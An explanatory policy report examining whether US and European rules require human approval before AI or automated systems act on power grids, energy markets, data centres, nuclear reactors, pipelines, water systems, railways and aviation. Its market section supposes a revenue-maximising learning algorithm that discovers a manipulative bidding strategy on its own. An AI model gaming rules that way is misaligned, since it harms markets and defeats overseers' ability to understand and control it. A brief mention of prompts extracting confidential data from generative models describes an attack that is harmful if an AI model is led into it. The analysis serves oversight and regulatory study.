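Dziho's advice to use the existing framework works only if the framework covers what AI tools do. The certification standard only partly covers software. It follows directly from the text that a company could not run the desk with an AI system alone, since only a person can pass the exam and hold the certificate. But the standard does not list tasks that the certified person must do without software, which suggests that AI could do most of the work as long as a certified operator was on shift.

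NERC's definition of an Operating Instruction requires a command by operating personnel, so on its ordinary meaning a program cannot issue one. In practice, this may weaken protection against machines giving orders, because the rules on training and repetition apply only to Operating Instructions. If software sends a signal straight to a breaker, nobody hears the command or repeats it back. The standards do not expressly forbid the signal, but fewer of their requirements apply to it than to an instruction given by phone.

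An operator who reads the software's list aloud has issued an Operating Instruction, even if the operator contributed nothing to it. A synthetic voice that phones the utility is harder to classify. If the operator approved the exact words, the voice is arguably just a means of delivery. If the software composed the message and placed the call by itself, the person who answers has not received an Operating Instruction and has no duty under the standard to obey it. During an emergency, that person may be unable to tell which has happened. NERC's definition does not resolve this, and companies would be wise to settle it before buying such a tool.

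The remaining gap concerns access. NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards govern the security of the computers that run the grid. CIP-004 requires companies to authorise electronic access to their more important systems based on need. Before giving a person access, the company must normally provide training, confirm the person's identity and check seven years of criminal history. Each quarter it must verify that people with active access have authorisation records.

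These rules suit an employee or contractor. An AI agent with its own username and password has no criminal history to check and cannot attend the training. A company might treat the agent as a tool of the employee who started it and rely on that employee's authorisation, or it might treat the agent like the accounts that ordinary programs already use, for example to copy data every night. Both readings are inferences, because the texts do not mention AI agents. The second is weak in one respect, because an agent chooses its next command based on what it finds, while the nightly program does the same thing each time.

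Remote access raises a similar problem. NERC's glossary defines "Interactive Remote Access" as access by a person and excludes communication between systems. Extra protections, such as multi-factor authentication, depend on that definition. An AI agent that opens a remote session and works through the screens acts much like a person, but on a literal reading it may fall outside the definition. The problem is smaller when a supplier runs the agent, because companies must be able to detect and cut off suppliers' remote sessions on their more important systems, including sessions between machines.

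A company could satisfy every access rule and still let an AI agent operate breakers. The CIP standards govern who or what may access a system, and a separate standard requires companies to authorise certain changes to its software. None of these standards requires a person to approve each switching command sent by a user with valid access. On this reading, an agent would need an authorised change to install a software update but might need only the right permissions to open a breaker. A certified operator with the same access could also open the breaker without anyone else's approval, but the company has at least tested that operator's competence.

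Companies have other reasons to be careful with these accounts. Walter and colleagues warn that attackers could use weak account controls to degrade a model's performance or obtain confidential data, and that carefully worded prompts can extract such data from generative models. FERC recently approved changes to the CIP standards. According to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*, the changes cover virtualisation (running several virtual computers on shared hardware), passwords for remote users of lower-impact systems, and the definition of a control centre. They make access more secure, but none of those subjects settles what kind of user an AI agent is.

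### Bids that nobody approves one by one

Software outside the control room can change what the grid does without advising the operator. The owner of a large battery makes money by charging when electricity is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Prices can change every five minutes, so many owners leave the bidding to software. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, can decide when a battery charges or discharges and submit its bids. The market operator's software then chooses among the bids and sends back a schedule. People have approved the trading strategy and the market rules, but an individual transaction may involve no person on either side.

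Some of the checks are automatic too. PJM and California's grid operator test whether a seller has enough competitors that could also relieve congestion on part of the network. If there are too few, the market software can replace the seller's offer with one based on its costs. This limits the harm from an excessive offer, whether a trader or an algorithm produced it, but only in situations the test covers.

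FERC's anti-manipulation rule covers conduct that such tests miss. It forbids any entity to use a fraudulent scheme, make misleading statements or engage in deceptive practices in connection with electricity sales that FERC regulates. The rule is binding and carries large penalties, but it does not require a person to approve a bid. To prove a violation, FERC must show that the company acted intentionally or recklessly. In ERCOT, whose wholesale sales are mostly outside FERC's authority, the Texas utility commission enforces its own rule against manipulation.

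The requirement of intent made sense in the cases FERC designed the rule for. In 2013 a JPMorgan subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million over bidding strategies in California and the Midwest. FERC's investigators had concluded that the bids were meant to trigger payments at above-market rates. Suppose instead that a battery owner tells a learning algorithm only to maximise revenue, and the algorithm finds a similar weakness in the market rules by trial and error. No trader has designed the scheme, and perhaps nobody at the company understands it.

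The company could still be liable. If its staff saw a strange pattern of payments and left the software running, FERC could argue that they were reckless. FERC would have a harder case if they had tested the software carefully and had no warning. This is an inference from the rule's wording, and it remains uncertain how a court would treat such a strategy. A firm therefore has some incentive to supervise its algorithm, but also an incentive not to learn too much about why the algorithm is making money.

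PJM's attempt to monitor bidding with machine learning shows how hard evidence of manipulation can be to interpret. PJM built the system after a participant defaulted in its market for financial transmission rights, which are contracts that let traders hedge against price differences between places. The system was meant to learn what normal bidding looked like and flag outliers for analysts, but changes in the market data kept breaking the displays, and PJM had only volunteers to watch them. PJM also had no procedure for responding to an unusual bid. Walter and colleagues point out that an outlier showed that one portfolio differed from the others but did not imply malicious intent. Better software might have found more outliers without helping PJM prove manipulation.

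### Twenty thousand batteries in garages

Companies called aggregators combine home batteries, electric cars and smart thermostats and sell their combined capacity as if it came from one power plant. Homeowners normally agree in advance, often keeping some battery charge for their own use. The aggregator's software selects which batteries to use and when. FERC's Order No. 2222, from 2020, requires the regional markets under FERC's authority to admit aggregations as small as 100 kilowatts.

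Suppose an aggregator controls 20,000 home batteries that can each charge or discharge at 5 kW, or 100 MW in total. If a faulty update makes them all charge when they should be discharging, the grid loses 100 MW of supply and gains 100 MW of demand, a swing of 200 MW. The system operator sees the effect and has to find power elsewhere. The homeowners consented when they joined the programme, and the aggregator might not employ any certified system operators. NERC's authority does not cover local distribution, so its control-room standards do not normally apply to these devices.

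The market operator can make the aggregator follow its rules, and a contract can give a utility power to limit the batteries. These controls may be effective, but neither necessarily requires a person to approve a particular charge or discharge. Asking 20,000 homeowners every five minutes would be impractical.

### Data centres that disappear in milliseconds

Data centres can cut their demand so sharply that the grid suddenly has too much power, the opposite of what happens when a power station fails. On 10 July 2024 a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, led to six successive faults. According to POWER Magazine (2026), the grid lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand almost simultaneously and its frequency briefly rose to 60.047 Hz.

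That rise in frequency is small because the Eastern Interconnection is so large, but a sudden loss of demand can also raise the voltage nearby. NERC's incident review traced the loss to the data centres' own backup systems. Some of them counted dips in voltage and, after three within a minute, moved the computers to backup power until staff reconnected them to the grid by hand. No person approved the disconnection. The computers may have been running AI, but no AI system decided to disconnect them, because the backup systems followed a fixed counting rule.

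Cryptocurrency mines have behaved similarly. NERC examined 26 events in ERCOT between January 2023 and September 2025 in which large electronic loads reacted to a disturbance. It found that mines could lose 17% to 95% of their consumption within milliseconds of an ordinary transmission fault. A mine using 200 MW could thus drop 190 MW, nearly the amount in the load-shedding example, with no instruction from a system operator.

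NERC first responded with advice and alerts. In May 2026 it issued a voluntary guideline aimed at data-centre developers and equipment manufacturers as well as the companies it already regulated, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026). Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes sudden drops and oscillations in demand that can limit operators' ability to respond in real time. Training a large AI model can cause such oscillations because thousands of processors work at the same time and then pause together to exchange results.

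NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions to Industry* (2026), a paper for its board, proposed a more urgent alert for publication on 4 May. The alert's seven actions covered subjects including modelling, commissioning, operations and protection. Grid planners, transmission owners and the organisations that run control rooms had until 3 August to respond, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026). NERC's rules require companies to answer such an alert, but it is not a reliability standard. The data centres were not among the companies that had to respond.

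On 16 July FERC made NERC's schedule for new standards compulsory. According to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026), the order required NERC to file standards for "computational loads" by 31 December, along with rule changes allowing it to register the companies responsible for those loads. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. POWER Magazine reports that FERC left NERC to set the size threshold and the obligations.

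Registration could matter as much as the technical rules. Section 215 already covers the grid's users, but National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) observes that regulators have generally treated demand as something for grid companies to plan around. A registered data-centre company would have its own duties and could face penalties for breaching them. A compliance presentation from PJM (2026) defines a "Computational Load Owner" and a "Computational Load Operator". The second term means the entity that operates the site, not a certified person at a desk.

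NERC's draft reliability standards for data centres and crypto loads passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). They would apply to computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposal does not bind data centres until FERC approves it.

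| Measure | Whom it addresses | Force | Human approval before load drops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC guideline, May 2026 | Grid companies, data-centre companies and manufacturers | Voluntary | No binding duty of any kind |
| NERC Level 3 alert, May 2026 | Grid companies | They must respond, but it is not a standard | Published accounts mention none |
| FERC order, July 2026 | NERC | Binding on NERC | No, it leaves the duties to NERC |
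| NERC filing, November 2026 | Large computational loads | Needs FERC's approval | Published summaries mention none |

PJM made its own proposal to FERC in November. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that the proposal included "ride-through" provisions, which concern whether large computing sites stay connected during a brief disturbance. PJM said it wanted to prevent incidents like one that occurred in its region on 22 July 2026.

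Regulators could require a named person or organisation to approve a site's protection settings before it connects. Requiring approval for each disconnection would be useless because the load can disappear in milliseconds, and waiting could damage computers that need to switch to backup power at once. NERC already has a model for approving settings in advance, the reliability coordinator's review of remedial action schemes. No NERC standard required the same review for the backup systems that took data centres off the grid in July 2024 after counting three voltage disturbances.

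## Who may operate a nuclear reactor's controls, and could AI be allowed to?

Some actions at an American nuclear power station require a particular person's consent. Grid operators earn a certificate through NERC's programme, while reactor operators hold personal licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that regulates civilian reactors. The NRC wrote its main control-room rules decades ago for people and fixed electrical circuits. Their wording leaves more room for AI than one might expect.

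### Who may touch what

Section 50.54 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets conditions on reactor licences. According to the online edition (eCFR), a company may not let anyone except a licensed operator manipulate a reactor's controls, though trainees and students may do so if a licensed operator directs them and is present. "Controls" here means only equipment that directly affects the reactor's power level or its reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction speeds up or dies down. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, are the best-known example.

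A different rule covers other equipment that can affect the reactor's power. Staff may operate it only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator who is at the controls. For example, if a technician bypasses a heater that warms the water on its way back to the reactor, colder water flows in. In most American designs, this speeds up the chain reaction and raises the reactor's power, even though nobody has touched a control rod. This rule requires human authorisation, whereas the rule on the controls themselves is about qualifications, although senior operators direct the work.

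A licensed person must be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on each shift, and one senior operator must always be in the control room. When staff load or move fuel in the core, a senior operator must supervise them directly and may have no other duties at the time.

An AI system cannot hold an operator's licence. Under Part 55 of the same title (eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*), the NRC licenses individuals, who must pass a medical examination. But the ban on unlicensed people moving the controls doesn't clearly cover a machine. Many plants have automatic controllers that move the rods in small steps to keep the water at the right temperature, and the NRC treats them as part of the plant. A company could argue that an AI controller is also part of the plant. The company would very probably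 still need the NRC's approval before installing one, because companies must seek a licence amendment for changes that significantly affect a plant's safety analysis.

### Getting a licence and losing it

Applicants take a written examination on up to 14 subjects, from reactor theory to emergency procedures, and those applying to be senior operators are tested on up to seven more. They also take an operating test, which combines a walk through the plant with exercises, usually on a simulator. Applicants must also have made at least five significant changes to reactivity or power, on the reactor or a suitable simulator. The licence is valid for one facility and lasts six years. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter.

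Licensed operators take an operating test every year and go through a retraining programme that lasts no more than two years. The standard programme includes a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity, and a failure of the instruments that measure the nuclear reaction. Operators therefore practise responding to faulty automation, which NERC's credentials standard does not itself require. Operators with an AI adviser would need a different exercise, in which every instrument works and the AI's recommendation looks reasonable but is wrong.

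The NRC can suspend or revoke an operator's licence, and wilful violations can lead to prosecution. The NRC can also fine the company up to about $372,000 per violation, per day. That is less than a quarter of FERC's maximum, but the NRC can order a reactor to shut down, which usually costs far more. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000 MW reactor loses $960,000 in sales for each day it is shut down.

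In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following year it fined the owner, Philadelphia Electric, $1.25 million and fined individual operators as well. The station stayed shut for about two years. The operators were licensed and had been in the control room, so a shift record would have shown nothing wrong. The NRC stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and they are more likely to discover such behaviour than an auditor who reads logs afterwards.

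### Stopping without permission

No operator has to approve an emergency shutdown, known as a reactor trip. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, the most common American type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Four separate sets of sensors measure quantities such as neutron levels, pressure and the flow of cooling water. If any two sets show a reading beyond its limit, circuits open breakers to cut power to the magnets, and the rods fall into the core within two or three seconds. Any other loss of power to the magnets also releases the rods, so many failures in the shutdown equipment cause a shutdown.

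The company proposes the limits and the NRC approves them as part of the plant's licence, so the automatic trip is authorised in advance. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, which is a valuable backup. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the breakers failed to open when the automatic signal arrived, and an operator tripped the reactor about 30 seconds later, roughly ten times as long as a working automatic system would have taken.

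Raising power depends much more on a person. Under a senior operator's direction, operators withdraw control rods or dilute the boron in the cooling water, since rods and boron both absorb neutrons. Interlocks can stop them from withdrawing a rod but don't initiate a power increase. The grid's automatic generation control cannot normally raise an existing nuclear plant's output unless a licensed operator consents. The main exception is the automatic rod controller, which can withdraw rods as well as insert them, but only within narrow limits. Some plants have disabled automatic withdrawal.

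This asymmetry makes sense because an unnecessary trip loses money and leaves the grid short of power, while an unwanted rise in power can damage the fuel. But a person or an automatic system still has to cool the reactor after a trip, because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat once the chain reaction stops. A reactor that was producing 3,000 MW of heat still produces roughly 190 MW one second after the trip and 30 MW an hour later.

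Emergency cooling therefore starts automatically too, and operators have sometimes made matters worse by intervening. At Three Mile Island in 1979, they cut back the emergency cooling water because they misread the reactor's state, and much of the core melted. Overriding an automatic system helps only if the operator understands the situation better than the system's designers did.

### A lighter class of operator

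New reactors can now be licensed under Part 53, an optional route intended mainly for advanced designs. The rule became final on 30 March 2026 and took effect on 29 April, according to the American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). It divides plants by whether their safety depends on people. "Self-reliant-mitigation" facilities meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident, as Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* explains. These plants use "generally licensed reactor operators" instead of individually licensed ones.

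A general licence covers everyone who meets its conditions, so the NRC doesn't examine each applicant. The plant trains and tests its own operators and reports their names to the NRC once a year, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile. Anyone who doesn't comply with the training and testing programmes may not hold a job that could involve moving the controls. This resembles the European grid rule under which companies certify their own staff.

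The final wording of eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* changes the operator's role in other ways:

| Subject | Existing plants (section 50.54) | New plants under Part 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the controls | Licensed operators only | Licensed or generally licensed operators only |
| Other equipment that may affect power | A licensed operator must know and consent | An operator must be monitoring plant conditions |
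| Changing output to follow demand | The same consent rule applies | An operator or an automatic system must be able to refuse |
| Number of staff | Fixed minimum in the regulation | A staffing plan that the NRC approves |

Monitoring is a weaker requirement than consent, because a technician at a Part 53 plant could adjust a valve that affects the reactor's power without first asking the operator who is watching the instruments. Even monitoring is not required during load following, which means raising or lowering a plant's output as demand changes. The rule permits load following if an automated control system can, on its own, refuse demands that could threaten safety. A signal from the grid could then raise a reactor's power without anyone agreeing to the increase, which the rule on knowledge and consent was written to prevent.

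The section does not limit the "automated control system" to fixed logic. An AI controller might therefore qualify, but the NRC would still have to accept it when licensing the plant.

Part 53 keeps one strict authorisation requirement, which covers emergency departures from a plant's licence conditions. A plant may depart from them if this is immediately necessary to protect the public and no adequate alternative within the conditions is apparent. While the plant has fuel in its reactor, a senior operator or a generally licensed operator must approve the departure before anyone acts. Existing plants have a similar rule. Software may be able to recommend a departure, but it cannot approve one.

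### Five levels of AI, and 71 guides

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, from 2023, sets out a provisional scale of what AI might do at a nuclear plant:

| Level | What the AI does | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | They do everything without AI |
| 1, insight | Helps with planning or guidance that would not affect safety, security or control | They decide |
| 2, collaboration | Makes recommendations that could affect safety, security or control | They check the recommendations and carry them out |
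| 3, operation | Makes decisions and carries them out | They supervise |
| 4, fully autonomous | Operates the plant and adapts to changes | None |

A human is in the loop at level 2 and on the loop at level 3. The reactor trip is at neither level, because the NRC distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system takes a set action under rules people wrote beforehand, while an autonomous system's training on data determines when it acts and what it does. As with grid relays, a trained model is therefore much harder to check in advance than fixed settings.

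The plan says that higher levels may need closer scrutiny, but it creates no duties. The NRC's legally binding requirements are in laws, regulations, licences and orders, not in the series of documents that includes the plan.

The agency then looked for gaps in its regulations and in more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. It published this review in October 2024. The NRC describes the existing framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas where more guidance might help. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a September 2025 update, lists 71 guides with potential gaps. One category is "implied manual actions", where a guide relies on a person to do something without expressly requiring it. If software takes over such a task, a company could follow every written instruction and still lose the human check that the guide relies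 on.

Other gaps are more practical. Some guides explain how to keep a control room's air breathable and its radiation low during an accident. Nuclear Engineering International notes that at a highly autonomous plant, this guidance could focus on protecting equipment instead.

Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, reported that the working group preferred new guidance to new regulations. It ranked a new rulemaking among its least desirable options, along with changing nothing, because few uses of AI in the industry were mature. Relying on guidance is reasonable for software that searches documents or monitors pumps. It would be less satisfactory for an AI system that moved control rods, because guidance isn't binding and the existing regulation doesn't clearly address the case. Dennis also acknowledged that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers have trouble judging whether an application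 is complete.

Much of the NRC's recent activity on AI concerns its own staff. The NRC's *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, published in September 2025, promotes AI for work such as document review and data analysis. The agency held a public workshop on AI in September 2026. Its website now calls the technology "super intelligence", following an executive order of 29 September 2026. According to the NRC's *Super Intelligence* page, the two terms refer to the same systems, so the new name does not mean that control rooms have more capable AI.

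### The document assistant at Diablo Canyon

Employees at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California already use a generative AI search tool, but for work far removed from operating the reactor controls. They use it to find and summarise information in the plant's many technical and regulatory documents. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, announced in November 2024 that it would install the tool, Neutron Enterprise, which was developed by the start-up Atomic Canyon.

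Using AI to search for records is closest to level 1 on the NRC's scale. Suppose an engineer asks the tool for a pump's maintenance history. The tool finds the records, the engineer uses them to plan a repair, and colleagues review the plan. If the repair could affect the reactor's power, a licensed operator must consent before the work starts. Several people would therefore have a chance to catch a wrong answer before it affected any equipment. The most worrying error would be a missing document, because each reviewer might rely on the same incomplete search.

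Software that monitors sensors could have more influence while appearing just as harmless. If a model wrongly classified a pressure sensor as still accurate and staff therefore postponed calibrating it, the reactor could trip too late, even though the model had never sent the reactor a command.

### Reactors with nobody on site

Developers' strongest argument for autonomous operation is the cost of staff. A site with one reactor currently needs at least four licensed people per shift, or 20 people across the five crews required to cover nights, weekends and training. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $4 million. For a 1,000 MW reactor that runs 95% of the time, this adds about $0.48 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. For a 5 MW microreactor, which might supply a mine or a remote town, it adds about $96, which could be more than the electricity is worth.

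Developers also argue that these reactors need less human help. Many designs use gravity and natural convection for cooling, and need little or no operator action when something goes wrong. In May 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles*. According to the NRC's summary, applicants could include features for remote or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. If ten of the 5 MW reactors shared the 20 people in the example, the cost would fall to $9.60 per megawatt-hour.

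The NRC would address the safety concern by restricting which reactors qualify. An NRC presentation describes entry criteria based on a design's characteristics, such as its ability to withstand heat and shut down, rather than its power level. The agency also asked for comments by 15 June on remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). Part 57 was still a proposal at that stage and gave no company permission to run a reactor without operators.

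Changes for other reactors may follow. The NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) listed a revision of Part 55 among the agency's planned proposals. In July, the agency published a package of reforms to licensing and safety oversight that runs to over 550 pages (Nuclear News, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, 2026).

Critics question whether the designs tolerate faults as well as developers claim. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better* (2021) that the NRC should require prototype tests before it licenses new designs for commercial use. Testing matters for autonomy because the case for removing operators depends on predictions of how a reactor will behave, and few microreactors have run long enough to check those predictions.

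Passive cooling addresses only part of the concern about AI. It protects a reactor when the controller does nothing, but a faulty or hacked controller might withdraw the control rods when that is most dangerous. The safety analysis would therefore have to cover the most harmful command the software could send, or the design would need a separate device that physically blocked that command. In a fleet that shares software and an operator, the same faulty update could reach ten reactors on the same morning, and one operator would have to deal with all of them.

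## What do the rules for pipelines, water, railways and air traffic require?

Pipeline companies already work much as microreactor developers hope to, with a few people in one room controlling pumps and valves hundreds of miles away. Many water utilities do the same on a smaller scale. Trains and airliners still have people at the controls, but the law for both sometimes gives a machine priority over one of them.

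### Pipelines: each company defines its controllers' authority

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US pipeline regulator, has separate control-room rules for gas and for hazardous liquids such as crude oil. It created both in a final rule, *Pipeline Safety* (Federal Register, 2009). The rules apply to companies whose "controllers" run pipelines through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that collects readings from distant equipment and sends commands back.

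The liquids rule, eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, requires a company to define in writing what its controllers may decide and do in normal operation, and their role when something goes wrong. The company chooses what those definitions say, so one could require a controller to approve every valve movement, while another could let software move the valves and ask the controller to watch. The company must also define the roles and qualifications of anyone else who can "direct or supersede" a controller's technical actions. The reference to qualifications suggests that the drafters had supervisors and engineers in mind, so it is unclear whether this requirement covers software that overrides a controller.

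The rule is much more specific about working conditions. Shifts must leave controllers enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep. Every month, the company must identify safety-related equipment that has generated false alarms or had its alarms inhibited. At least once a year, it must check that controllers have enough time to analyse and react to alarms. The rule doesn't mention AI, but that check would matter if a new AI tool doubled the number of warnings. Each year, the company must also test its communication plan for running the pipeline manually, which gives staff some practice at working without the software.

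Inspectors can examine a company's records, and the company must be able to show that any departure from its procedures was necessary for safety. PHMSA can fine a company up to about $273,000 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $2.7 million for a related series of violations. PHMSA's *Cited Regulation Information* sorts enforcement cases by the paragraph they cite, such as the gas rule's paragraph on fatigue. But a gas distributor with fewer than 250,000 connections is exempt from most of the gas rule, including the duty to define controllers' authority.

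Some pipeline equipment acts automatically, such as relief valves that open when pressure gets too high and pumps that can shut themselves down. Since 2022 PHMSA has required most large new pipelines to have valves that can quickly isolate a rupture. A company can choose valves that a controller closes remotely or valves that close automatically, so a person's decision and an approved setting are equally acceptable under the regulation.

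A controller's approval can do little to prevent harm, as an accident in Michigan showed. In July 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline ruptured near the town of Marshall during a planned shutdown. The leak-detection software raised alarms, but control-room staff attributed them to gaps in the column of oil, a harmless condition that can produce similar readings, and restarted the pumps twice. The leak continued for over 17 hours until a gas utility worker phoned to report oil on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board found that about 81% of the 840,000 gallons spilled had escaped during the two restarts. Enbridge's own procedures told staff to shut the line down if they couldn't explain such an alarm within ten minutes. PHMSA had already issued its control-room rule, but companies had until October 2011 to comply with its first requirements.

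### Water: a certified operator must be "available"

Water utilities answer mainly to the states, which enforce their own rules against them and their operators. In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set minimum standards for certifying the people who run public water systems. If a state's certification programme does not meet those standards, the EPA must withhold 20% of the federal grant that funds the state's loans to water systems.

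The EPA's 1999 guidelines cover water systems that serve homes all year, and places such as schools that have their own supply. A certified operator must be in charge of each system. Anyone who makes decisions about treatment that affect public health must also hold a certificate, which normally requires an examination, a high-school diploma and work experience. A designated certified operator must be "available" on every shift.

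The guidelines let states decide whether "available" means at the plant or at home with a phone and a laptop. They also don't address whether software may change a chemical dose without approval, although dosing pumps have long adjusted chlorine automatically as water flow changes. A utility could argue that nobody needs a certificate when software changes the dose, because nobody is making a decision. That reading would defeat much of the purpose of certification, but the guidelines don't clearly exclude it.

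A group of states around the Great Lakes and the upper Mississippi has tried to fill the gap with recommended design standards that cover unattended treatment plants. Under the standards, a plant's owner should identify the equipment that software will control and the conditions that will shut the plant down automatically. They bind a utility only where a state adopts them.

In February 2021 an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide jump from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Small amounts of this chemical make water less acidic, but large amounts cause burns. The operator restored the old setting at once. Local officials blamed a hacker, but the FBI later could not confirm an intrusion, and a former city manager said that an employee had probably made the change by mistake. In either case, the control system allowed a 111-fold increase without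 requiring confirmation. Officials said that other checks would have caught the problem before the water reached customers. Software that rejected any dose outside an approved range would have been a more reliable safeguard than depending on an operator to notice the change.

### Railways: the computer can take the brakes

An American train driver (locomotive engineer) must be certified and needs authority from a dispatcher or a signal before entering a section of main track. In September 2008 an engineer who had been sending text messages passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and his commuter train hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Within weeks, Congress required positive train control (PTC) on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic materials. By the end of 2020 PTC covered all of the roughly 57,500 required route miles.

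Positive train control (PTC) must be designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, unauthorised entry into work zones and movement through a wrongly set switch. A computer on the locomotive tracks the train's position, receives its speed limits and how far it is authorised to travel, and continually calculates its stopping distance. For example, a freight train travelling at 50 mph that can slow by half a mile per hour each second would take 100 seconds and about 0.7 miles to stop. The computer warns the engineer before the train comes within that distance of a red signal, and applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't slow down enough.

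At that point, the engineer's consent doesn't matter. Federal rules prohibit tampering with or disabling safety equipment on a locomotive, and offenders can be fined and barred from the job. If PTC fails during a journey, the train can normally continue only under restrictions such as a lower speed. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national regulator, had to certify each railway's PTC system before the railway could use it in service.

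Even so, the computer only enforces limits that other people have set, including the dispatcher's decision about where the train may go. It can't check whether a limit is sensible, so an error in its track database could let a train take a curve too fast. Like the automatic trip on a reactor, it errs towards stopping. Some freight trains also have software that works the throttle to save fuel while the engineer supervises, but PTC can stop those trains too.

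### Air traffic: whom a pilot should obey

Under eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, an American pilot in command is the "final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as necessary, and must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if it asks for one.

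That authority is narrower in routine flight. A clearance is permission from air traffic control to fly a certain route or height. According to eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot who has received one must get it amended before deviating from it, except in an emergency or in response to a collision-avoidance alert. The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate of a pilot who breaks this rule. The rules for pipelines and water rarely require authorisation for a particular action in this way. In practice a human controller gives the clearance, but US regulations define air traffic control as a "service", which would not obviously exclude a clearance that software composed and sent.

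The exception for alerts covers the collision avoidance system that most airliners carry. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) explains that the equipment contacts the transponders of nearby aircraft, whose replies reveal their distance, direction and usually their altitude. It first warns the crew about an aircraft that might become a threat. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend, or not to. When both aircraft have the equipment, the two systems coordinate so that, for example, one crew climbs while the other descends.

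Coordination fails if one pilot follows the onboard equipment and the other follows a controller. On 1 July 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the Russian jet's equipment issued an instruction to climb, while the DHL plane's equipment issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed the equipment, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people aboard both.

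European law now gives an advisory from an aircraft's collision avoidance system priority over a controller's instruction. The British text of the rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre.

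American law allows pilots to leave a clearance to follow an advisory, whereas the European rule requires them to. The FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995) codified this permission, which had been agency policy during the system's trial period. The FAA's current non-binding guidance adds that the equipment does not reduce the crew's authority or responsibility for a safe flight.

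One reason to trust the machine is that a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately than the aircraft's own equipment, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast, according to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal. A long-range radar may take 12 seconds to turn once, and in that time two jets approaching head-on, each at 480 knots, get 3.2 nautical miles closer. Looking out of the window can also mislead a pilot, because the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the alert.

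Delay is also dangerous. Suppose the alert comes 30 seconds before two aircraft would meet, and the pilot should climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Ignoring the time needed to reach that speed, a pilot who reacts in 5 seconds gains 625 feet, while one who first spends 15 seconds consulting the controller gains 375. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, calls the crew's timely response the most important single factor in the system's performance. FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) reprints older guidance that warned pilots not to hesitate because of a clearance or fear of later scrutiny by the agency. Pilots therefore needed both permission to follow the alert and confidence that nobody would punish them for doing so.

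The collision-avoidance system has priority only once it has issued an advisory, and it can't issue one about some aircraft, such as those that don't report their altitude. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) requires the equipment on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh over 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers, which leaves out many small aircraft and all drones. Pilots must still look for those. UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* accordingly keeps the pilot responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

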